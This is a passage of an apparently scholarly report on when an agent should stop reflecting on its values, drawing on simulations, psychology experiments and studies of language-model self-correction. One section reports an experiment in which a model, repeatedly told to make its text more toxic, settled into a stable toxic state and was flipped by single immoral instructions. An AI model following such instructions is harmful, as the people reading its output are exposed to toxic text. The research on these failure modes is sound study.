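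The linear variant with local search did better when systematicity had more weight than account. It then reached a global optimum more often than any other variant, including those with a full search. Its results are also higher if we count every branch instead of every distinct endpoint, because many branches led to the same good states. Counted this way, 54 per cent of the branches ended at a global optimum and 95 per cent ended with consistent commitments. But set-ups with the most ties count the most in these figures, so they don't show how a typical agent would do.

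The director could make up for some of the loss by repeatedly running a search that takes little compute, breaking ties differently each time, and keeping the endpoint with the highest $Z$. She could compare the scores without knowing whether any endpoint was a global optimum. If each run had a 35 per cent chance of reaching a global optimum (the squared local variant's share when we count branches) and the runs were independent, at least one of five runs would reach one 88 per cent of the time. But runs from the same starting point probably get stuck in the same places, so she should expect a lower success rate.

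### Whether different agents end up in the same place

Beisbart and colleagues' four examples give some reason for optimism about agreement. Three start from different sets of commitments, one of which is inconsistent, and all three end at the same full equilibrium, with "save as many lives as possible" as the only principle. The fourth, the run in the table above, can also end there, depending on a random choice. The director and two colleagues who disagreed at the start could therefore come to agree without talking to one another, each by revising their own opinions.

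The wider simulations are less encouraging, because even one starting point often leads to several equally good results. With the squared score, 62 per cent of the set-ups had more than one global optimum. Giving less weight to faithfulness to the initial commitments put the global optima of a single set-up further apart, because those commitments no longer kept them close.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled a community in which each agent is guaranteed to reach its own equilibrium. Even with various constraints on how the agents deliberate, they found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. They argue that this is due to the details of how agents reconcile principles with cases, which can lead even agents who start from the same place to different views.

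The order of cases could be one such detail, as the order of the two memos was for the director. Suppose two deputies start with the principle "save as many lives as possible" and also think that Dorn's clinic should stay open. The first considers the clinic right away and gives up the principle. The second starts with vaccines and the reserve, which the principle handles well, and by the time she considers the clinic, she trusts the principle enough to close it.

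So if the director's deputies settled on different views, she couldn't infer that one of them had started with worse judgements or reasoned carelessly. She also couldn't treat their agreement as strong evidence if they had gone through the same cases in the same order.

### What the models leave out

In Beisbart and colleagues' model and in Freivogel and Cacean's variants of it, the sentence pool never changes. An agent can't think of mobile care and then divide it into nurses and a hospital bus, as London and Mohseni's agent could, because the pool has no sentences for options that nobody has thought of yet. A fixed point in the model therefore shows only that the agent has no more revisions to make using the sentences it was given.

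No new arguments arrive in the simulations either. Suppose the director has settled on "help the worst off first", which implies that she should keep a reserve, send nurses and pay for travel. Her finance officer then shows her that the fund can't afford all three. Her theory now implies a contradiction, so it no longer counts as a theory, and she has to start revising again. She had reached a fixed point that was even a global optimum for the original arguments, but she couldn't have told from her score that a single new argument would undo it.

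Beisbart and colleagues describe their model as one of narrow reflective equilibrium. They suggest that one could build background theories into the list of arguments, which would bring the model closer to the wide form. But someone would still have to write that list before the agent started, and a person looking for objections to her own view doesn't have the list yet.

The model also treats all commitments as equally firm. But a director who is certain that the worst off matter and only mildly inclined to close a clinic would normally give up the view about the clinic first. Beisbart and colleagues say they left out degrees of firmness to keep the model simple and that adding them would be straightforward.

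Finally, the model leaves out the cost of making an adjustment. In the run that began with five commitments and no principles, steps 2 to 4 raised $Z$ by about 0.016, 0.004 and 0.001, and steps 5 and 6 did not raise it. A person who had to pay for each step might reasonably have stopped before the end. But $Z$ measures how well the director's opinions fit together, not how good her budget is, so she can't weigh a gain of 0.001 against the 30,000 euros a round costs until she decides how much a better fit is worth to her.

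## Experiments on people and language models that revise their judgements

A programmer can compare a simulated agent's final score with the best possible score, but a person has no such score and notices only that her opinions now agree with one another and have stopped changing. Psychologists have studied how people reach this point, and computer scientists have run comparable tests on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text.

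### Arguments that shifted to fit a verdict

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to judge an invented lawsuit. Jack Smith, a shareholder in a software company called Quest, posts a warning about the company on an Internet bulletin board. The share price collapses, Quest goes bankrupt, and it sues Smith for libel. The two sides disagree on six points:

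- whether the message was well-founded
- whether the message or bad management ruined the company
- whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors
- whether he broke a company rule about notifying management first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

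Before the students heard about the case, they rated its issues, which were posed as unrelated questions about other people and companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the issues again. Holyoak and Simon put all the ratings on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour Quest.

Fifty-four students took part in the first experiment. Holyoak and Simon excluded from the main analysis the six who changed their minds between a preliminary leaning and their verdict. Of the other 48 students, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was as ambiguous as Holyoak and Simon had intended. Yet three-quarters of these 48 rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

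The table gives the average ratings in this experiment and two later ones. In the third experiment, Holyoak and Simon tried to influence the verdict by describing Smith to some students as an honest critic of companies and to others as an unscrupulous manipulator. The averages for that experiment leave out Smith's motive, which the descriptions were directly about.

| Experiment | Group | Before the case | After the verdict |
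|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 students) | Decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| | Decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| 2 (19 students) | Decided for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| | Decided for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |
| 3 (64 students) | Read about a dishonest Smith | −0.27 | 0.93 |
| | Read about an honest Smith | 0.01 | −0.71 |

These are large effects. The F statistics imply that the verdict accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in how the students' ratings shifted in the first experiment and 31 per cent in the second. In the third, the description of Smith accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation on four of the remaining points.

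The students' opinions also became more closely connected. In the first experiment, Holyoak and Simon calculated 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict. Only 2 were significantly positive before the students read the case, compared with 20 afterwards. At first, students who thought the Internet was like a newspaper were slightly more likely to think it was like a telephone system (a correlation of 0.28). After the verdict, students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other (−0.65).

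Holyoak and Simon also tested whether the students chose a verdict first and then adjusted their opinions to defend it. They told 30 of the 54 students to wait for another judge's ruling in a related case, which never came, and meanwhile asked them for a preliminary leaning and a set of ratings. These ratings had already shifted and didn't change significantly after the verdict, so the students' opinions seem to have become more consistent with each other while they were still deciding. But 24 of the 30 kept their first leaning, and some of them may have already made up their minds when they gave the ratings.

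Some of this shifting is reasonable. If Smith is dishonest, his message is more likely to be false, and reflective equilibrium depends on adjustments of this kind. It is harder to see why Smith's character should affect anyone's view of a pay dispute at another company, but Holyoak and Simon found such an effect. They gave the students in the third experiment a second case that shared only one issue with the first, the choice between the newspaper and telephone comparisons. Students who had read about a dishonest Smith were more likely to favour the side that used the newspaper comparison, even on the separate question of who deserved credit for the company's profits. The evidence that coherence spreads this far is weak, because this effect was only just statistically significant and the description's effect on the newspaper comparison in the first case was not significant by itself.

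The health director could go through the same process. Suppose she reads that a contractor cheated the fund on a village clinic, and she starts to lean towards town vaccines. Over the next hour, she comes to believe that village roads are worse than she thought, nurses are harder to recruit, and the villagers' needs are less urgent. By the end, all her opinions support her budget, and reviewing them again changes nothing.

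The fact that her opinions now fit together is poor evidence that she has the right budget. Suppose people reach a coherent view 95 per cent of the time when they are right and equally often when they are wrong. Then reaching one shouldn't change their confidence. Holyoak and Simon's case had no correct verdict, so their experiments can't measure the real percentages, but they do show that people can become coherent and confident on either side of an evenly balanced case in less than an hour.

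### Remembering where one started

The second experiment also tested memory. A week after the verdict, Holyoak and Simon asked the students to recall the ratings they had first given. Those who had decided for Quest remembered an average of −0.36, which was almost exactly right. Those who had decided for Smith remembered −1.32, though their actual average had been −0.30. They seemed to think they had been on Smith's side all along. Only 18 students completed this part, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).

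If this effect is real, it causes problems for both stopping rules. An agent that misremembers its earlier values may believe that a round of reflection left them unchanged when it changed them a lot. It may also underestimate how often reflection has changed its mind, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest using that record to estimate the value of more study. Beisbart and colleagues' program avoids this problem by storing the agent's initial commitments, and the director can do the same by writing down her weight and her reasons on Monday morning.

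People's judgements can also become coherent again after they change their minds. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports further studies with a complex legal case. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their evaluations of the facts shifted to match. So if a deputy persuades the director to reverse her decision, she may soon find that the facts seem to support the new decision just as well.

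### Philosophers who were asked to reflect

Professional philosophers might do better than students, because they have practice looking for irrelevant influences on their judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

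Schwitzgebel and Cushman had each participant judge two cases, in random order, in which someone kills one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. One was *Switch*, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other was either *Push*, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or *Drop*, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

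| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When *Switch* came first, 24 per cent gave *Push* and *Switch* the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when *Push* came first. Because the order was random, at least 21 people in every 100 would have answered this question differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. For *Drop* and *Switch*, the corresponding figures were 46 and 70 per cent.

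Either answer can be part of a coherent view. A person who rates *Push* as worse can appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. A person who gives both the same rating can reject the doctrine. Each would then have a principle that fits her judgements, but that fit wouldn't show her that she would have judged differently if she had seen the cases in the other order.

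Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the others. Reflection influenced their judgements, since only 39 per cent of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the other participants.

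Philosophers did not show detectably smaller order effects than the other participants either. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion about these problems before the experiment, and the order had no less influence on this group. The order seemed to affect ethics specialists more than other philosophers, but the difference is not statistically significant. Among specialists, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally with *Switch* first and 56 per cent with it second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent among the rest. This comparison includes only 99 specialists and doesn't show that expertise makes people more suggestible. With groups this small, Schwitzgebel and Cushman could also have missed a modest benefit of expertise or of having a stable opinion.

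Philosophers were as vulnerable to wording as the other participants. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read the same choice described by how many would die. On the first problem of this kind, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32 per cent when it was about lives saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

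David Mandel has suggested that this effect of wording could be rational if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem, where people saw the opposite wording. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those the opposite wording had produced when it came first, as if people were holding to their earlier choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that another rational explanation might exist.

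The evidence about general principles is mixed. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases substantially influenced which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The 2015 study did not find this for the doctrine of double effect, which 59 per cent of philosophers accepted after seeing *Switch* first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. It did find that the choice of cases mattered for another principle. Among philosophers who had judged *Drop*, 32 per cent said it was morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had judged *Push*.

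The participants thought for only a minute or two, which is far from wide reflective equilibrium. They never saw both orders or learned how others had answered, and they couldn't return to the question a week later. A defender of reflective equilibrium can reasonably say that the experiment tested the judgements the method starts from, not its result. But Rawls's method starts from considered judgements, and most of these philosophers seem qualified to make them. The experiment also suggests that people can't reliably tell whether their own opinions have settled, since an opinion that someone calls stable may still depend on which case she saw first.

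The director therefore shouldn't expect to avoid order effects by warning herself about them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback, might work better than asking them to think harder.

### A language model that settles in either direction

Researchers can put a language model through many rounds of revision and erase its memory between trials, which they can't do with people. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied whether repeated revision leads to a stable result. They asked a model a question and then repeatedly told it to review and improve its answer, without pointing out any errors.

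They used six tasks. Two were directly about moral content: completing sentences without toxic language, and answering questions without relying on stereotypes. A third was to recognise harmful responses. The other three were to write a sentence containing given concepts, answer questions about pictures, and locate objects in pictures. The model revised its work for ten rounds in the two writing tasks and for five in the others.

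Performance improved and then levelled off, on average within six rounds and usually after the first in the multiple-choice tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-correction comes with "convergence guarantees", but this goes beyond their evidence, a set of performance curves over five or ten rounds. A flat curve also shows only that the average has stopped changing. A model that gives 90 acceptable answers out of 100 in every round may give them to different questions each time.

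The most important result for the coherence rule comes from a control condition in the sentence-completion task, in which Liu and colleagues instructed the model in every round to make its completion *more* toxic. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text, then measured how closely the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) matched the classifier's pattern for toxicity. With these immoral instructions, the measure also settled, but at a more toxic level than when the model received no instruction to correct itself, so the instruction determined which stable state the model reached.

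In another condition, Liu and colleagues gave the model moral instructions in every round except 2, 5 and 8, when they gave an immoral one. Each time, the hidden states immediately became much more toxic, despite the earlier moral instructions. A single immoral instruction reversed the model's moral state, so their term for it, "irreversible", is misleading. They use it to mean that the state persists while the instructions remain moral.

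Fast convergence and this kind of instability can have the same cause. As an invented example, suppose toxicity runs from 0 to 1, a moral instruction moves the model 70 per cent of the way to 0.1, and an immoral one moves it 70 per cent of the way to 0.9. If the model starts at 0.5, a moral round takes it to 0.22, an immoral round then takes it to about 0.70, and another moral round takes it to 0.28. Both maps are contractions with $k = 0.3$, so each would settle within a few rounds if repeated. But a map that settles quickly also quickly erases the effects of earlier rounds, so the model's state depends mostly on the latest instructions.

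The instruction is part of the refinement step $R$. The instructions "make this less toxic" and "make this more toxic" have different fixed points, and a model at either one would meet the fixed-point condition of the coherence rule. To know whether the result is good, we have to judge the instruction, which the model did not choose.

Liu and colleagues attribute the convergence to falling uncertainty. They argue that the instructions activate moral concepts inside the model, which make its answers vary less in meaning, so its performance levels off. They used changes in the hidden states to predict whether uncertainty would rise or fall, and were right about 83 per cent of the time. This shows that the hidden states and uncertainty are related, but not that one causes the other. Growing certainty wouldn't be a sign of better judgement anyway, since Holyoak and Simon's students also became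 more confident as they approached opposite verdicts.

These results may not carry over to current systems. The main model was Zephyr-7B, released in 2023 and very small by today's standards. The tasks with pictures used GPT-4, but the control condition and the interventions used only Zephyr-7B. A more capable model might refuse an immoral instruction or resist one that contradicts the rest of the conversation. Also, the model revised sentences and answers rather than its values. The experiments show only that a language model can settle into a stable state for reasons unrelated to whether the state is good.

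### Corrections without a diagnosis

A model may improve its answer without recognising what was wrong with the old one. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one example, Mark and Margaret see a small child crying alone in a playground, and the model has to say which of them lacks empathy. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the story.

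They first asked the model to avoid stereotypes in its answer. Separately, they showed it a biased version of the story and asked whether the story contained a stereotype about a particular group. Where the model had corrected itself successfully, it answered this second question correctly 67 per cent of the time for gender, 65 per cent for age and 63 per cent for nationality. Guessing would be right about half the time, since the question has only two possible answers.

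Liu, Qi and colleagues then trained models on short texts to find out what helped them correct themselves. The full version of a text described the situation, stated that a stereotype was present, and described the fair thing to do. Removing the statement about the stereotype gave the best or joint-best results in nine of ten comparisons. Adding a longer explanation of where the stereotype came from usually made the results worse. For the smallest model, it reduced accuracy on gender questions from 84 to 70 per cent. Models trained to correct themselves better also got worse at diagnosing stereotypes in half of the comparisons.

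The researchers conclude that moral self-correction relies on shortcuts. The models seem to learn what a fair answer looks like in a familiar kind of question without having to identify the unfairness. All five models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The researchers suspect that the smallest models depend on shortcuts the most.

The shortcut works as long as new questions resemble the old ones. A model that has learned to answer "nobody can tell" will do well on every question like the one about Mark and Margaret, and further review won't change its answers. But it may give the same answer when the story makes clear that Mark walked away from the child. Similarly, if the director has learned to add a village nurse whenever a budget looks unfair, her budgets may soon stop changing under review even though she has never worked out what she owes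 the villagers.

### Whether Claude endorses its constitution

Some developers want their models to agree with the values they are trained to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that the company intends for its language model, Claude. Amanda Askell is the primary author, and Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on idealized values introduced galaxy Joe, wrote significant parts of many sections. Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude will also care about and endorse these values, and will feel free to explore and build on them.

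In this report's terms, this is a hope for self-endorsement, and Anthropic has tried to measure it. It gave four models the full text and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it, according to notes, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, on one of the company's system cards (its published reports on its models). It also asked what they would change and which provision was weakest. Claude Mythos Preview began with "yes" all 25 times. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed the text consistently, after discussing tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 per cent of responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that these models disagreed with the text, since a response can be favourable without explicitly endorsing it.

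These answers are hard to interpret because the models had learned from the document they were judging. Anthropic describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. If the training worked, a model would endorse the text whether or not the values in it were good, just as Carlsmith's brainwashing victim would approve of having been brainwashed. A high rate of endorsement is therefore evidence that the training succeeded, but only weak evidence that the values are good. The models' objections may be more informative, particularly if different models independently criticise the same provision.

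Asking the same question 25 times measures how consistently a model answers, not whether its answer would hold up under reflection. To test for a fixed point, researchers would have to give the model strong objections over several rounds, vary their order, and see whether its position changed. Liu and colleagues' control condition suggests a further test, in which the instructions between rounds push in different directions. If a position survived only when the instructions encouraged it, its stability would be due to the instructions.

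### The cost rule applied to code

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, apply the cost rule to decide when a language model should stop revising a program. Progress is easy to measure in this task because the model receives a score for the program it writes. It can then try again, at a cost.

The experiment used a collection of programming problems called EffiBench and three low-cost commercial models: Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Each program gets a score $x$ between 0 and 1, which is 0 if it fails its tests and otherwise depends on how much time and memory it uses compared with a reference program. The system always keeps the best program so far, so the best score can't fall.

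Hammar and colleagues first ran each model for ten rounds on 50 problems. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose at a steady rate throughout. They then estimated how much another round should improve a given score, and found that the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises.

Let $\beta$ be the value in dollars of a perfect score and $c$ the price of a round. The best policy under these assumptions is to stop as soon as the score reaches a threshold $\alpha$, which is the lowest score at which

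$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1} - x_t \mid x_t = \alpha] \le c$$

This is the cost rule with $\Delta_t$ written out. The score never falls, and higher scores leave less to gain, so the case is monotone and looking one round ahead is enough. The threshold is also the same in every round.

For example, a round with Haiku 4.5 costs about 1 cent. If a perfect program is worth 1 dollar, the system should continue as long as the expected improvement in score from another round is more than 0.01. If a perfect program is worth only 1 cent, the system should accept the first program, because even the largest possible improvement would be worth no more than the round costs.

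The rule also has the form of Simon's satisficing, with $\alpha$ as the aspiration level. Simon doubted that real agents could calculate the best level, but Hammar and colleagues could estimate it because they had data from the same models on 50 similar problems. At the prices they report, collecting that data cost about 5 dollars for Haiku 4.5 and less for the other two, and calculating a threshold took seconds. As with Hansen and Zilberstein's tables, someone who uses the threshold thousands of times can mostly ignore the effort of finding it.

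They tested the policy on 50 other problems from the same collection, using four values of $\beta$. They compared it with fixed budgets of one to six rounds and with an earlier adaptive rule that estimates which of eleven possible thresholds is best. The threshold policy had the highest average value after costs for every model and every $\beta$. The best fixed budget was larger when quality was worth more, so no single number of rounds worked well throughout.

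This is good evidence for the cost rule because the policy beat a range of fixed budgets, not just one that might have been badly chosen. Hammar and colleagues call the gain in cost-efficiency significant, but they present it in a bar chart without stating how much money the policy saved. The test also used the same kind of problems that were used to set the threshold. On a new kind of problem, the estimated improvements might be wrong, and the policy could stop too early or too late. The proof requires gains to shrink exactly as the fitted curves do, an assumption that Hammar and colleagues hope to relax.

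### Why moral revision has no such score

The tests stay the same while the model rewrites the program, so if a round makes the program slower, its score falls and the system throws the new version away. The director can't discard a bad round of reflection this way, because the round may have changed the weight she would use to judge it.

If she kept her weight at 0.8 and scored every draft budget by it, she could use the threshold policy to decide when to stop improving the budget. The policy wouldn't help her decide whether 0.8 was right, which is what she was trying to work out on Monday.

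The experiments on moral self-correction do have outside scores. Liu, Mao and colleagues used an automated service to rate the toxicity of the completed sentences, and the questions about stereotypes have correct answers. One could combine such a score with Hammar and colleagues' rule and stop a model once its sentences were rated low enough for toxicity. Unlike a test for convergence, this would distinguish a model that settled on harmless sentences from one that settled on toxic ones. But the score only measures how well a model meets the standard of toxicity chosen by the people who built it, so it can't show whether that standard needs revising.

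Some defects in judgement, such as the influence of order, can be measured without knowing the right answer. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the share of people who rated *Push* and *Switch* equally differed by 21 percentage points depending on which case came first. A way of reflecting that reduced this gap to 5 points would remove most of an influence that hardly anyone would defend. By this measure, the extra time participants spent in the reflection condition produced no detectable gain, so even a slight drawback would have been a reason to skip it.

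The director could run the same check with a group of deputies, giving half of them the memos in one order and half in the other, and repeat it with new deputies whenever she changed how they deliberate. This would give her a score that doesn't depend on her weight and that could improve or get worse. But the score would cover only one kind of mistake, so deputies who had all made up their minds before opening the memos would still score perfectly.

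## Cases where the two rules disagree

The coherence rule and the cost rule often lead to the same decision. In the table, "coherent" means that the values meet the coherence rule's two conditions under whatever review the agent carries out.

| Values | More reflection | Coherence rule | Cost rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Not worth its cost | Stop | Stop | The director's weight has settled and she has run out of useful distinctions |
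| Incoherent | Worth its cost | Continue | Continue | Her principles clash over a large part of this year's budget |
| Incoherent | Not worth its cost | Continue | Stop | Francene goes round in a circle of holidays, but rarely |
| Coherent | Worth its cost | Stop | Continue | The director has not yet separated clinics from nurses |

The last case is possible because the agent's usual review may leave out other kinds of reflection, such as splitting an option in two.

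### A cycle that costs more to repair than to keep

Francene's preferences among three holiday cities go round in a circle. Suppose that each full circle of swaps costs her 1 unit of money and that she expects to go round twice in her life, for an expected loss of 2. She could sort out what she wants from a holiday, but that would take time and effort worth 5 units to her. Under the cost rule, she leaves the cycle in place and expects to be 3 units better off than under the coherence rule, which requires her to keep reflecting.

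Her calculation works only because she can measure the damage in money. The marginal gain $\Delta_t$ is an improvement in the agent's best option, and Francene has no best option among the three cities. London and Mohseni's theorems don't cover her either, because they assume preferences that form a consistent ranking.

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they lead to a sure loss. The same concern about losses gives the best defence of leaving Francene's cycle alone, because removing it would cost her 5 and save her an expected loss of only 2. She also has a cheaper remedy. If she refuses to buy back any ticket she has given up, she will block the last swap in every circle without working out which city she likes best.

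A defender of the coherence rule can answer that her estimate of two losses may be too low, since anyone who discovers the cycle can exploit it repeatedly. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a travel agent will take her round the cycle 400 times before she notices, her expected losses rise from 2 to 6, and the repair is worth 5 after all. Agents with many potential exploiters therefore have good reason to repair their cycles. But the objection only corrects the estimate she used in the cost rule and gives no reason to reject the rule.

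Some inconsistencies seem worth repairing however much effort it takes. Suppose two villages are alike in every way that matters, but the director gives a clinic to one and refuses the other because she happened to think of a different principle each time. The fund loses no money, but the second village has a serious complaint. Many people would say that a public official must treat like cases alike, however long it takes her to work out how.

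The cost rule can take this complaint into account. If unequal treatment is a grave wrong, the director should count ending it as a large gain. But she can't repair the inconsistency at any price, because that could mean spending the whole 10 million euros on reviewing her principles, and neither village would get a clinic. She probably has other inconsistencies too, and "at any price" gives her no way to decide which to repair first. Checking a large set of commitments can take longer than any deadline allows, so an agent that refused to act until it had removed every inconsistency might never act.

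The objection is stronger when the conflict affects the values that the agent uses to measure the gain. Suppose another round costs 30,000 euros, and the director would value the improvement to the budget at 20,000 euros by one of her principles and 200,000 by the other. The cost rule gives no definite answer until she addresses the conflict. If the two figures were 20,000 and 25,000, she could stop without choosing between the principles, because both are below the cost. So she can calculate the gain by each principle, and she needs to resolve the conflict first only if one gain exceeds the cost and the other does not.

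### Coherent values with much to gain

In the other conflict, the director has consistent values but expects to gain 2 by splitting village care, at a cost of 0.4. London and Mohseni conclude from cases like hers that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". They compare the gain to option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

One argument for stopping is that the 2 is her own guess about distinctions she hasn't drawn yet. If she is as optimistic as Horsch and Poole's estimator was, she will refine for too long, whereas she can check her existing judgements without guessing. She might also talk herself into different values while believing she was only making her old ones more precise.

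But the next round is worth doing unless her guess is more than five times too high. As long as she keeps all her old comparisons, she risks only the 0.4. The cost rule therefore gives the better answer here, though its advantage shrinks if the round might overturn those comparisons.

### Treating a conflict as evidence

An agent could combine the rules by using the cost rule to decide when to stop and treating any conflict found among their values as evidence that more reflection is worthwhile. Suppose the director thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that another round would improve the budget by 100,000 euros, and that otherwise it would have no effect. The expected gain is 20,000 euros, less than the 30,000 euros the round would cost, so she should stop.

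She then notices that two of her principles clash. If she finds such clashes before 60 per cent of the rounds that pay and only 20 per cent of those that don't, the chance that this round will pay rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.43$$

The expected gain is now about 43,000 euros, so she should continue. If clashes were equally common before both kinds of round, she would learn nothing from this clash.

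To use this rule, she has to estimate how much more often conflicts appear before worthwhile rounds than before other rounds. She needs a ratio of at least 1.7 here, and she can estimate it from a record of past rounds if she can tell which ones were worthwhile. She should give less weight to finding no conflict, because the students Holyoak and Simon studied quickly formed coherent views of an evenly balanced case. The rule doesn't change Francene's decision, because she already knows how much she loses from her conflict.

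### Reopening a question

The director could also stop because another round costs more than she expects to gain from it, and write down what would make her start again. She expects to gain 20,000 euros at a cost of 30,000, so the gain would have to be 1.5 times as large to match the cost. If the gain grows in proportion to the budget, she should reopen the question when the fund exceeds 15 million euros, or when a new assistant or a faster computer brings the cost of a round below 20,000. Francene can likewise reopen her question if she comes to expect more than five losses or if the cost of a repair falls below 2.

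These triggers suit a bounded agent because she can watch the size of the fund and the price of a round without re-estimating the gain every week. New information is harder to handle because she can list some events in advance, such as an outbreak or a critical audit, but not arguments that nobody has made yet. If she reopens the question for every new argument, lobbyists can keep her busy indefinitely, but if she ignores them all, she might miss the one that should have changed her mind. She therefore needs to estimate how often a quick look at a new argument leads to anything. Reopening the question also won't help if she has already done something she can't undo.

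### Reflecting before an irreversible act

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth. Development can't be undone, but a decision-maker who preserves the wilderness can still develop it after learning more. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision "quasi-option value".

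Suppose the director can sell the building that houses Dorn's clinic, and the sale is worth 6 to the fund. Keeping the clinic is worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, depending on what she would conclude about the fund's duties to remote villages. She expects to reach a conclusion within a year, and a year's delay reduces the value of either choice by 1.

| Plan | Keeping it is worth 10 | Keeping it is worth 0 | Average |
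|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep it permanently | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 9 | 5 | 7 |

She should wait. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure the benefit of waiting. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that she keeps the clinic for the year. It is 2 here, because waiting would be worth only 5 if she learned nothing. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure, developed for investments, is how much more waiting is worth than selling now, which is 1.

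If she could undo the sale, she would have a fourth plan, to sell now and reflect afterwards. Let $r$ be the cost of undoing it. Half of the time she would buy the clinic back, gaining $4 - r$, so the plan is worth $6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - r)$ whenever $r$ is below 4. This is better than waiting if $r$ is less than 2. The cost rule therefore implies that irreversible acts require extra reflection, provided that the agent compares reflecting before the act with reflecting after it. The example also shows that dividing acts into reversible and irreversible is too crude, since the better plan depends on the size of $r$. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that an agent who delays can miss an opportunity.

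To apply the rule, the director has to estimate what she would lose by waiting, how hard the act would be to undo, and how likely reflection is to improve her choice. The last is the hardest to estimate. Delay has no quasi-option value if she can't resolve her ignorance, and if her values are under-defined in Gloor's sense, she may be as undecided after a year of thought as she was before.

### The long reflection

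Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster is low and stays low. It would then take time to work out what it really wants. Ord calls this phase the long reflection and has suggested it might take centuries or more. Only afterwards would humanity pursue its potential. MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years before anyone settles other star systems, and elsewhere he has mentioned a million years.

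Ord's condition for ending the reflection applies to one act at a time. He thinks humanity should be confident enough about the broad shape of its aims before taking each bold step that might be irreversible. People could therefore finish thinking about one step while still arguing about another. MacAskill has expressed a more ambitious hope, that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Waiting for this would mean applying something like the coherence rule to an entire civilisation, and humanity might wait forever.

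Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that there is one answer to converge on. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he points out that classical and Christian ideals have remained irreconcilable for two thousand years, although each seems good in its own terms. He also asks why people who had sustained a philosophical project for 10,000 years would want to end it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated communities seldom converged, which gives some support to his doubt about a single answer.

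### What delay would cost

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that if each of the roughly $10^{13}$ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them.

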